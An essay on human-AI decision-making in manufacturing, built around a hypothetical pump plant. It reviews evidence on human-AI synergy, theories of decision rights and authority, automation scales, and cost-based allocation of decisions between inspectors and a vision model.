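### A test for symbiosis

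The first half of the claim is true only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Researchers call this synergy. Augmentation is a weaker standard that requires the pair to do better only than the person alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports positive outcomes in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI. That is good evidence of augmentation, but it doesn't show whether the AI alone would have done better still.

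Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when synergy occurs. For each case they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were right or wrong. Synergy then depends on how well each side's errors are corrected by the other. An invented batch of 1,000 housings illustrates this:

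| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 860 | 40 |
| Operator wrong | 90 | 10 |

Alone, the model judges 950 housings correctly and the operator 900. Suppose any verdict they agree on stands and the operator settles the 130 disagreements. If he catches 30 of the model's 40 errors and wrongly overrules it on 20 of the other 90 disagreements, the pair gets 960 right, more than either alone. If he instead wrongly overrules it on 40, the pair gets 940 right, more than the operator alone but fewer than the model.

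To beat the model, he has to correct more errors than he introduces. Here, that means deciding correctly in more than 90 of the 130 disagreements, or 69%. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give about 925 correct verdicts overall, halfway between his score and the model's. Beating the model gets harder as it improves, because he has fewer errors to catch and more correct verdicts he could wrongly overturn.

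People may also gradually lose the habit of correcting an AI that has a strong advantage over them. Campagner and colleagues found this "dominance trap" in seven clinical case studies. Synergy was still possible with some automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), as long as the people and the AI made mistakes on different cases.

### Evidence from experiments

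The largest test of synergy before generative AI became common is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

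On average, pairs of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). The organisation would therefore have done better, on average, by giving the whole task to whichever was stronger.

The average combines two opposite results. The pair scored 0.46 above the people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair beat both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which fits the arithmetic of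 the 1,000 housings.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better party alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27). They did somewhat better than that party when creating open-ended work, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Rejecting a part and stopping a robot are choices among fixed options, so the negative figure is the relevant one for much of the pump plant's work.

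The experiments may have combined people and AI poorly. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were positive on average (+0.22), but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Pairs did better where the person and the AI divided the work, though this correlation may reflect other features of those experiments.

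AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the earlier team found the same pattern in data it extracted by hand from different experiments, most of them on older kinds of AI.

Both meta-analyses mostly measure average performance, but a plant may care more about one rare, expensive mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person involved can make sense if this slightly lowers average performance but prevents some very costly errors. For example, a plant might accept scrapping a few more good housings if a cracked one could burst in a hospital's pump.

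### Heatmaps at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result from an experiment with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defective boards. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, with a score under 90 suggesting a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap laid over the picture to mark where the AI suspected a defect.

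Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved everything. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years of experience. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards caught and the share of good boards accepted.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
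| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good boards accepted (calculated from the other rows) | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

Workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI, as the meta-analyses would predict. They missed about five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight good boards, while the AI missed two defects and rejected about three good boards. Workers with the heatmap missed about two defects and rejected less than one good board on average, so their small lead over the AI came almost entirely from rejecting fewer good boards. They overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score, and spent no longer on each picture.

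The experiment is strong evidence that heatmaps helped these workers use the AI, but weaker evidence of synergy. The pair outperformed the AI alone by 0.7 percentage points, and the reported significance tests compare the two groups of workers with each other, not with the AI. No group worked without AI, so it is unknown whether these experienced inspectors would have beaten both the pair and the AI on their own. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that 14% of the boards were defective, more than inspectors normally see. Inspectors who see one bad part in a thousand may pay less attention. The published version lists EthonAI, a Zurich company that sells AI software to manufacturers, as an author's present address.

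A second experiment in the same article shows that heatmaps don't always help people catch an AI's errors. In it, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without and 82.2% for the AI alone. But they overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those without heatmaps overruled 57.7%. The heatmap group's higher accuracy came from following the AI more often when it was right.

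### Adaptation in both directions

Workers can adapt to an AI only if they find out when it was wrong, but most experiments don't give participants this information. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study consisted of a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

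When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human-AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people got both, the pairs tended to do better (+0.30), but this estimate comes from 24 results and its range includes zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so another difference between them may explain the gap. In three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual answers, people learned over time to side with a better-performing AI when useful signals were available.

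This may help explain the Siemens result. The workers got no feedback either, but they could easily check a heatmap by comparing the marked spot on the circuit board with the picture of the faultless board. Amateurs recruited online for the same task improved by 6.3 percentage points with the heatmap, nearly as much as the Siemens workers, which suggests that being able to check mattered more than years of experience. For the pump plant, the practical lesson is to tell the operator what happened to the housings he passed, and a pressure test the same afternoon would teach him more than a customer's complaint three months later.

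Machines that adapt to workers are at an earlier stage. In their survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (September 2026), Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo looked for systems that measure a worker's condition live, change the schedule or the division of tasks in response, and let the worker influence the result. Among 39 core papers, they found no validated system that did all three in an industrial setting.

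Some existing systems do part of this. Some robots adjust their behaviour when a person's mental load rises, but they do not change the schedule. One controller adapts the workflow during production and lets people override it, but it measures only machines and workpieces. Another system identified straining tasks from a recorded video of one operator and moved them to cobots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%. However, it redesigned the workstation only once and did not respond to how tired anyone was that day. Some scheduling models include fatigue, but they use the same standard fatigue curve for everyone.

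The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, so it would miss a complete system that a company runs but has never described in public. Outsiders could not check how well such a system works. The survey is therefore good evidence that no complete system has been publicly tested, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

Pereira and colleagues partly blame the separation between research fields, since people who study bodily signals rarely work with those who study scheduling. There is also a technical mismatch, because a fatigue estimate is noisy and differs from person to person, while scheduling software expects a definite number. They nevertheless consider physical fatigue sensing mature enough to use. In their best example, 43 manufacturing workers wore sensors for heart activity, skin temperature and movement, and the software could predict their fatigue continuously. But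 it became much less accurate when trained on one demographic group and applied to another, which gives some reason to doubt that the technology is ready. Mental fatigue is even harder to measure, and according to the survey no method does so reliably across different workplaces.

Adaptation also doesn't necessarily benefit the worker. If software learns exactly how fast an operator can go before he makes mistakes, a manager could use it to keep him at that limit all day.

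### A line that slows for a tired worker

Suppose the pump plant gives its operators wristbands that measure heart rate and movement. Software uses the data to estimate how tired each operator is. When an estimate passes a threshold, the line slows by 10%, and nobody asks the operator first or tells them why.

Some of the slowdowns will be mistakes. For example, software that makes an estimate every 15 minutes will make 32 in an eight-hour shift, and the operator might be too tired in 4 of those periods. If the wristband detects 80% of the tired periods and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, it will slow the line about six times, and about three of those will be false alarms. Coffee, a cold or a new medicine can change a person's heart rate, so the same people may keep getting false alarms.

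This arrangement is not symbiosis. The line responds to the operator much as a thermostat responds to a room, but nobody explains the changes of pace to him, so he can't learn anything from them, except perhaps that wearing the band loosely affects them. He also has no part in choosing the threshold or judging whether the system works, tasks that Licklider assigned to the human partner. Nobody has compared the result with what he would achieve if he set the pace himself.

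Slowing the line without asking the operator could still be a form of care. The safety controller stops the cobot without asking him, and he wouldn't want it to ask. Tired people often misjudge how tired they are, and an operator with a production bonus has a reason to keep going. Slowing the line at the right moment could prevent an injury to his back or fingers.

But the safety controller can trigger a protective stop using only the position of his arm at that instant, without identifying him. The wristband, by contrast, estimates his health, and the estimate is linked to his name because the software has to be adjusted to each person. The danger is also less immediate than with a protective stop, so there is usually time to ask him. Management could protect everyone without collecting any data by adding a break or lowering the normal speed.

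The wristband could also be a form of surveillance, depending largely on who can see the estimates and what they may do with them. A line leader could use the same data to see who tires first, which could affect who gets the good shifts or keeps their job. Deleting the data immediately would only partly help, because everyone on the line can see the slowdown and would know after a few weeks during whose shifts it happens. Pereira and colleagues describe such signals as sensitive biometric data under strict privacy protection, and warn that adapting someone's tasks to them without being open about it can make workers distrust the system and fear for their jobs.

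Asking for consent would end the secrecy, but it would achieve little else if the operator expected to lose his bonus or his supervisor's goodwill by refusing. To make refusal practical, the plant would need to protect operators who don't wear the band, for example with a button that lets anyone slow the line. One operator's consent also doesn't cover his colleagues, whose pace changes with his. Pereira and colleagues want consultation before such a system is introduced and a chance to override each change before it takes effect. They also want field trials to test whether those two steps protect workers' autonomy.

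Feedback would change more, because the wristband could vibrate and let the operator choose between slowing the line and carrying on. His answers would correct false alarms and help the software learn his particular signs of fatigue, which proved difficult in the study of 43 workers. He would also learn how far to trust the wristband, so he and the software would be adapting to each other. The fatigue estimates could stay on the wristband, which would send the line only the request to slow down.

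The operator might still decline a slowdown when he shouldn't. The plant could let him postpone it once and then apply it anyway, provided he knew the rule beforehand and had a say in it. The plant should also try giving some operators only the button and others both the button and the wristband. If the operators with wristbands had no fewer injuries and made no fewer mistakes, the plant would have no good reason to keep measuring their heart rates.

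## What it means to hold a decision right

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out or check a given decision. Several parties can hold rights over the same decision. With a wristband that vibrates and lets the operator choose, for example, the software proposes slowing the line, the operator accepts or declines, and the line controller changes the speed. Somebody may later check whether the slowdowns prevented any injuries. Plants don't always make clear who holds which right. In Harvard Business Review's *The Best Manufacturers Build AI with Workers, Not for Them* (2026), a line worker says that as automation spreads, "it's not always clear what decisions we're still responsible for".

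### Four steps in a decision

This way of splitting a decision comes from economists who were studying companies rather than machines. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four steps:

- Initiation is coming up with proposals.
- Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation is carrying out the chosen ones.
- Monitoring is measuring how well the people who made and carried out the decisions did, and rewarding them accordingly.

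They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". When the pump plant buys a robot, a production engineer writes the proposal and later installs the machine, so she manages the decision. The plant's management controls it by approving the money and checking after a year whether the robot has paid for itself.

Separating management from control matters because whoever manages a decision often bears little of its cost. If the robot stands idle, the engineer still gets her salary and the owners lose their money. She may also have wanted the robot partly because it was interesting to work on. Fama and Jensen expect people in her position to drift away from the owners' interests unless somebody else ratifies and monitors what they do. Auditors similarly recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not also record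 the customers' payments. One person can still manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision.

Owners don't know enough to avoid the problem by deciding everything themselves. Much of the relevant knowledge is hard to pass on, which Fama and Jensen call "specific". The operator knows which fixture sticks on cold mornings, and writing down everything like that would take him longer than acting on it. It is therefore more efficient to let the people with the knowledge propose and carry out decisions, and to have others control those decisions. The controllers can draw on what colleagues learn about each other's work, which their superiors can't easily see.

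Separation has drawbacks, and a small workshop may do better without it. If the owner knows every machine, does the work and bears the losses from his own mistakes, a second person to approve his choices would mostly slow him down. Fama and Jensen support their theory by comparing how corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits are organised, and arguing that badly organised ones don't survive competition. That is reasonable evidence about whole organisations, but it doesn't show what happens when a factory moves one decision from a person to a machine.

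The theory fits software better than people in one respect, because software bears none of the cost of its mistakes. The vision model loses nothing when it scraps a good housing, and neither a bonus nor the threat of dismissal will make it more careful. The people monitoring it have to respond in other ways, such as retraining it, changing its threshold or switching it off.

Fama and Jensen's account fits injuries less well. In it, the owners carry most of the risk, while most other people receive agreed payments. But the operator who works beside the cobot risks injury to his hand. By the same reasoning, he needs somebody to control the cobot's decisions on his behalf, although Fama and Jensen don't draw this conclusion.

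### Formal and real authority

Someone who ratifies a decision may not know enough to judge it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their example, a company's shareholders have little control over the board, the board may follow the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

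In their model, a principal (such as a boss) has formal authority, and an agent (her subordinate) looks for projects. Each of them may find out what the possible projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent finds out, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. Her approval is sensible when he knows more and their aims are not too far apart.

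Now let the pump plant's operator be the principal, and let the agent be software that recommends machine settings. The model needs four quantities:

- E is the probability that the operator learns enough to judge for himself.
- e is the probability that the software has a recommendation.
- B is what the best setting is worth to the plant, compared with leaving the machine alone.
- α is the share of B that the plant gets, on average, from the setting the software recommends.

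Before counting the operator's effort, one decision is worth on average

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose he is busy, so that E is 0.1, while e and α are both 0.9 and B is €100. Out of 100 decisions, he makes 10 himself. He approves the software's recommendation in 81, and in the other 9 there is no recommendation, so the machine stays as it was. He appears in the plant's log as the person responsible for all 100 decisions, but he had real authority over only 10. An operator who approves every recommendation because he never has time to look into one has an E of zero, which leaves him with formal authority but no real authority.

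The same model shows why this tends to happen when the software is good. Checking one more decision gains the plant (1 − αe)·B, which is €19 here. If the software improves until e is 1 and α is 0.99, the gain falls to €1. Two minutes of checking by someone who earns €36 an hour costs €1.20, so on these figures he should stop checking, unless the plant fears a rare and very expensive mistake. Once he stops, his authority has passed to the software without anyone deciding to transfer it.

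Aghion and Tirole name other conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, including a superior with too much to oversee, a decision that can't wait, and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. Timing also matters. They mention that outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is in front of them usually have to accept it. An operator who first hears of a new schedule when the castings are already on the machine is in much the same position.

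Formal authority alone is still useful to the operator. If a principal knows that some option would harm her, but not which one, she can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that the proposed option isn't the harmful one. The operator could refuse any setting until the software shows that the setting stays within the tool's load limit. He doesn't need to know which setting is best, but he must be able to verify the evidence, and the plant must allow him to wait for it.

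*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most theories of this kind are older than modern AI and don't consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. Aghion and Tirole's agent may prefer a project because it means less work or helps his career. An AI model has no such motives, but its designers may have given it a target that differs from the plant's, such as output per hour when the plant also has to pay for worn tools. That lowers α just as a subordinate's ambition would.

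Software can also gain real authority by selecting which options people see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs between them, while managers give final approval. Suppose the scheduling agent shows the line leader three sequences, all of which postpone the maintenance of machine B. She can choose any of the three but can't choose whether to postpone the maintenance, and she may not notice that this was a decision.

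A record of approvals won't show any of this, because an operator who checks carefully and one who never looks will both approve nearly everything if the software is nearly always right. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI companies that let AI agents propose research, suggests slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many the staff override. The pump plant could mix 20 faulty settings in with the real ones and block them from reaching the machine. An operator who stops 18 clearly has some real authority, while one who stops 2 has very little. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) looks instead at the firm's arrangements: whether frontline workers may act on an AI's recommendation themselves, whether it goes to them or to their supervisor, whether there is a procedure for disagreements, and whether workers have a say in what the AI does. Those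 arrangements are easier to inspect, but a plant could have all of them and still have an operator who approves everything.

Even the operator's formal authority may be less secure than it looks. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority in a firm exists only at the top, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Aghion and Tirole allow for contracts or laws that give employees an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. If the plant's management merely announces that operators may reorder the queue, Baker and colleagues' description fits better, since management can withdraw the permission next month.

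### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers usually describe the division between people and machines with a scale. The best-known one comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT on controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. It has ten levels of automation, which run from a computer that gives no help to one that acts without telling anyone. Applied to resequencing orders in the pump plant, they look like this:

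| Level | What the computer does | Resequencing orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The line leader works out the queue herself |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every workable sequence |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows her three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows her one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | She presses "accept" and the queue changes |
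| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The queue changes in five minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | She gets a message afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | She hears about the changes that the software selects |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She can neither follow nor change the queue |

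The scale measures different things at different points. The lower levels differ in how many options the person sees, the middle ones in who starts the action, and levels 7 to 9 in how much the person finds out afterwards. The scale also leaves out the cost of reversing a decision. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can stop him later at some expense. The principal does so only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. If undoing a new sequence requires a €200 changeover, the line leader will let a €50 mistake stand and reverse a €1,000 one. At level 7, then, her power to override depends heavily on how long a changeover takes.

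In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed applying levels of automation separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. When the plant changes a machine setting, sensors collect the data, software analyses them, the operator picks the setting, and the controller applies it. Automation is low at the selection stage and high at the other three. A single number for the whole task would fall somewhere in between and would not show that the operator still makes the choice.

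These stages overlap only partly with Fama and Jensen's steps. They cover reaching one decision and carrying it out, with no separate stage for ratification or monitoring. Approval appears only as a feature of levels 5 and 6. The closest thing to monitoring is that, at some levels, the computer reports what it did.

A level also doesn't specify who "the person" is, or how much time or information that person gets. At level 5, the one who presses "accept" could be the operator, the line leader or a technician at the software supplier. Somebody also has to design the software, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of authority, which includes setting an AI agent's objective, limiting its actions and controlling the records it consults to check whether it may act. Engineers, buyers and vendors often settle these points in their ordinary work, outside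 the documents in which a company records its decision rights. If a supplier changed the scheduling agent's award rule in a software update, the plant's orders would run in a different sequence, but the level would still be 7.

Coarser scales have the same problem. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) reports that supply chain researchers increasingly treat authority as a continuum between people and AI. The World Economic Forum's *Explore the future of industrial work* divides industrial tasks into "human-led", "human-with-machine" and "machine-led". The Forum expects 64% of tasks in production and 44% in the supply chain to become machine-led, and 67% in maintenance to become human-with-machine. These shares show roughly where people will still be working, but not whether anyone at a machine-led station can refuse what the machine proposes.

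Scales like these also suggest that people lose whatever authority the machine gains. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to this in 2020 and proposed separate scales for automation and human control, so that a design can score highly on both. A digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it.

The pump plant's cobot supports his objection, because the safety controller and the operator can each stop it without reducing the other's power to do so. For a restart, the plant could require both to agree. The older view is right for some decisions, though. Only one order can be next on machine A, so if the operator and the scheduling agent choose different ones, one choice has to be overridden. Authority can also disappear without anyone gaining it, as in the 9 decisions out of 100 for which the operator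 didn't know enough and the software had no recommendation.

### Dividing the rights in the pump plant

The table below uses the four steps to show what each design would mean for the plant's six decisions. The plant is hypothetical. The European Commission never specified who decides in Industry 5.0, so the second row for each decision shows only one way to put the vision into practice.

| Decision | Design | Initiates | Ratifies | Implements | Monitors |
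|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | 4.0 | Safety controller or operator | Nobody at the time; a safety engineer sets the conditions beforehand | Safety controller | Safety engineer |
| | 5.0 | Safety controller or operator | Nobody at the time; the engineer sets the conditions after consulting operators | Safety controller | Safety engineer and operators |
| Reject a part | 4.0 | Vision model | Vision model, by the quality engineer's threshold | Sorting gate | Quality engineer, from monthly scrap figures |
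| | 5.0 | Vision model | Vision model in clear cases, operator in doubtful ones | Sorting gate | Quality engineer and operator, from same-day pressure tests |
| Change a machine setting | 4.0 | Software | Operator | Machine controller | Process engineer |
| | 5.0 | Software or operator | Operator, who sees the reasons and the alternatives | Machine controller | Process engineer and operator |
| Resequence orders | 4.0 | Scheduling agent | Scheduling agent; line leader if an order will be late | Scheduling agent | Line leader |
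| | 5.0 | Scheduling agent or operator | Operator; line leader if an order will be late | Scheduling agent | Line leader |
| Assign tasks to workers | 4.0 | Scheduling agent | Line leader | Workers | Line leader |
| | 5.0 | Workers and line leader | Line leader; a worker can appeal to the plant manager | Workers | Line leader and a workers' representative |
| Buy another robot | 4.0 | Production engineer | Management | Production engineer | Management |
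| | 5.0 | Production engineer or operators | Management, after consulting workers | Production engineer, with operators testing it | Management and a workers' representative |

The two fastest decisions are mostly ratified in advance, through the safety conditions and the vision model's threshold. A worker who wants to influence these decisions therefore needs a say when the engineers set those conditions and that threshold.

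The Industry 4.0 plant leaves most of the resequencing to the scheduling agent, which proposes a sequence, approves it and carries it out. Only monitoring always stays with a person, the line leader, and her figures on late orders may also come from the agent. If they do, decision management and decision control are hardly separate. She could easily fix that by taking the dispatch times from the warehouse instead.

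The operator ratifies machine settings in both designs, so a chart of formal rights alone would show almost no difference. In the Industry 5.0 version, he also sees reasons and alternatives, can make his own proposals and learns how they turned out. These add to his real authority only if he has time to use them. The process engineer remains as a monitor because an operator who proposed, approved and checked his own settings would combine management and control, which Fama and Jensen would object to in a person as much as in a machine. The table doesn't show whether the operator or the software would choose better settings.

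### Two cases from the World Economic Forum

Published descriptions of real factories seldom specify who holds each right. The World Economic Forum's *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026), a playbook published on 23 June, aims to help companies redesign work around machines. Under its approach, machines take over tasks that need speed, scale or pattern recognition, while people move towards judgement, accountability, governance and handling exceptions. People already had a similar role in Industry 4.0. The work behind the playbook included factory visits and more than 40 consultations with industry leaders, policymakers, academics and workforce experts, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026).

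Business Standard describes two of the playbook's cases and mentions no comparison group in either. The Forum says on its *Case studies* page that it developed such studies with "leading organizations", so the results are best read as the companies' own claims.

ACG, a pharmaceutical company based in Mumbai, has a plant that makes more than 5,000 product variants on equipment over sixty years old. Operators used to set up the machines from experience, and the settings varied between operators, which hurt yields and quality and lengthened lead times. ACG then trained models on more than two years of past data, which now prescribe the initial settings. Operators enter these settings and refine the models based on the results.

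In Fama and Jensen's terms, the model initiates, the operator implements, and the operator does at least some of the monitoring by correcting the model. It is unclear who ratifies, because Business Standard calls the settings "prescribed" in one sentence and "recommendations" in the next. If operators may refuse a setting, the system is at level 4 of the ten-level scale. If they may not, the software decides and a person carries out its decision. The ten-level scale has no place for this combination because it assumes that a computer that decides more also does more, but the four stages can describe it as high automation of selection and low automation of implementation. Either way, much of the real authority over the initial settings has probably passed from individual operators to the model, though operators get some of it back if their corrections change what the model prescribes next.

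ACG has used similar models at its capsule plant in Pithampur, which may or may not be the plant in the playbook. FICCI's *Agenda of the Visit*, a tour programme for the Pithampur plant, lists "machine setting recommendations", and The Medicine Maker describes the models there as part of the company's Industry 4.0 initiatives. Evidently, one can't tell from the Industry 4.0 label who may refuse a setting.

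The other case is Schneider Electric, where new technicians wear augmented-reality glasses that display manuals, live diagnostics and suggested solutions, partly with the help of generative AI. The technicians verify and improve the suggestions in what the company's case study calls a "calibrated trust loop". The AI gathers and analyses information and initiates by proposing a repair. The technician ratifies the proposal, carries it out and reports back, so she formally holds more of the rights than ACG's operators do. Automation is high for information, perhaps level 3 or 4 for the decision, and absent from the repair.

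Business Standard reports that the glasses halved the time new technicians need to master the job. The technicians may be learning faster, or they may need to know less because the glasses provide the knowledge. If the glasses suggest replacing the contactor when the fault is in the wiring, a veteran can tell that the suggestion is wrong. A beginner has the same formal right to reject it but may not know that she should. Schneider Electric could test which explanation is right by comparing how technicians trained with and without the glasses handle a few faults for which the suggested repair is wrong.

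## Giving the decision to whoever decides better

The simplest way to divide decisions is to give each one to the party with the lowest expected cost of error. The plant calculates this cost by multiplying how often a party makes each kind of mistake by what that mistake costs, then adding up the results. The pump plant could then settle its six decisions by measurement rather than by general opinions about people and machines. However, handing over a decision can change the figures that justified it.

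### Fitts's list

An early version of this idea comes from air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report that sought a general way to divide responsibility between people and machines. It listed eleven abilities:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
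| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively (generalising from examples) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

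Taken literally, the list means engineers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful, and admitted they couldn't foresee what machines people would build. Models trained on examples now surpass people in parts of at least two abilities where the list put people ahead, perceiving patterns and reasoning inductively.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a theory of what engineers automate rather than a manual for deciding what to automate. Engineers have mostly automated routine work and left diagnosis and planning to operators, as the theory predicts. But this shows only that the list describes common practice, which may be mistaken. The paper also names many factors the list omits, including fatigue, stress, job satisfaction,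 safety and cost. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods (2002) reject such lists altogether in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms the work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so an engineer can't move one task to a machine and expect everything else to stay the same. Suppose the vision model takes over inspection. The inspector now examines only the housings that the model flags as doubtful, and he no longer handles the hundreds of ordinary ones that kept him familiar with what a normal casting looks like. His error rate in the old job is a poor predictor of how he will do in the new one. Instead of asking who does what, Dekker and Woods would ask how people and automation can "get along together".

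*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an article on Dekker's website, adds that comparing people with machines encouraged engineers to make people perform more reliably, like machines. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. They also object that theories of partnership are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function. They have a point, because somebody must still decide whether the sorting gate opens for a particular housing. The plant can meet much of Dekker and Woods's criticism by measuring people after the change to the new arrangement and again later.

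### What the mistakes cost

Suppose the plant has 1,000 housings to inspect, of which 20 are defective. A missed defect costs €400 in returns and repairs, and rejecting a good housing costs only €20 because the foundry can remelt it. The vision model misses 5% of defects and rejects 2% of good housings. An experienced inspector misses 15% and rejects 1%.

| | Vision model | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
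| Defects missed | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of missed defects | €400 | €1,200 |
| Good housings rejected | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Cost of false rejections | €392 | €196 |
| Total | €792 | €1,396 |

The model should make the decision, since it saves €604 per 1,000 housings before counting wages and software. Pairs of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone, so having both judge every part would probably lead to worse decisions.

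The result depends on three numbers that can change. If a missed defect cost less than €98, the inspector would be the cheaper choice, because he scraps fewer good parts. He would also be cheaper if the foundry improved until fewer than about 5 castings in 1,000 were defective, even if his accuracy and the model's stayed the same. The model would also lose its advantage if its miss rate rose above about 12.6%. That could happen, for example, if castings from a new foundry had a shinier surface than those in the training photographs.

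The right to reject parts should therefore depend on performance that somebody keeps monitoring. This monitoring is difficult because a housing with a missed defect leaves the line looking like any other accepted part. At a miss rate of 5%, about 1 in 960 accepted housings is defective, and at 15%, about 3 in 960 are. A pressure test on 100 accepted housings would therefore usually find no defects in either case.

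A better test is to send 100 housings with known defects past the camera. The model should miss about 5 of them, or about 15 if its miss rate has tripled. If the plant returns the decision to the inspector whenever the model misses 10 or more, it will do so needlessly in about 3% of tests when the miss rate is still 5%, and will catch a rise to 15% about 94% of the time. The test housings have to be made of the new material, because defective castings from the old foundry would test only whether the model still works on those. Until the plant has collected enough housings made of the new material, it would be sensible to let the inspector decide.

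A fixed cut-off is crude. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a policy that continuously adjusts an AI's authority by Bayesian learning, starting with an estimate of how well the AI performs and revising it as results arrive. The pump plant might first let the model reject only the clearest cases, then widen its authority as the pressure tests confirm its decisions. This works best where results arrive quickly, and less well for a decision such as buying a robot, where the plant would wait a year for each result.

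If people always follow a machine's advice, they can't find out whether some of it was wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who gets an alert to replace a pump. She has a spare ready but deliberately ignores the alert to see whether the old pump keeps working. If she had replaced it at once, she couldn't have learned whether the alert was false. Similarly, somebody has to cut open a few of the housings that the vision model rejects to check whether they are defective.

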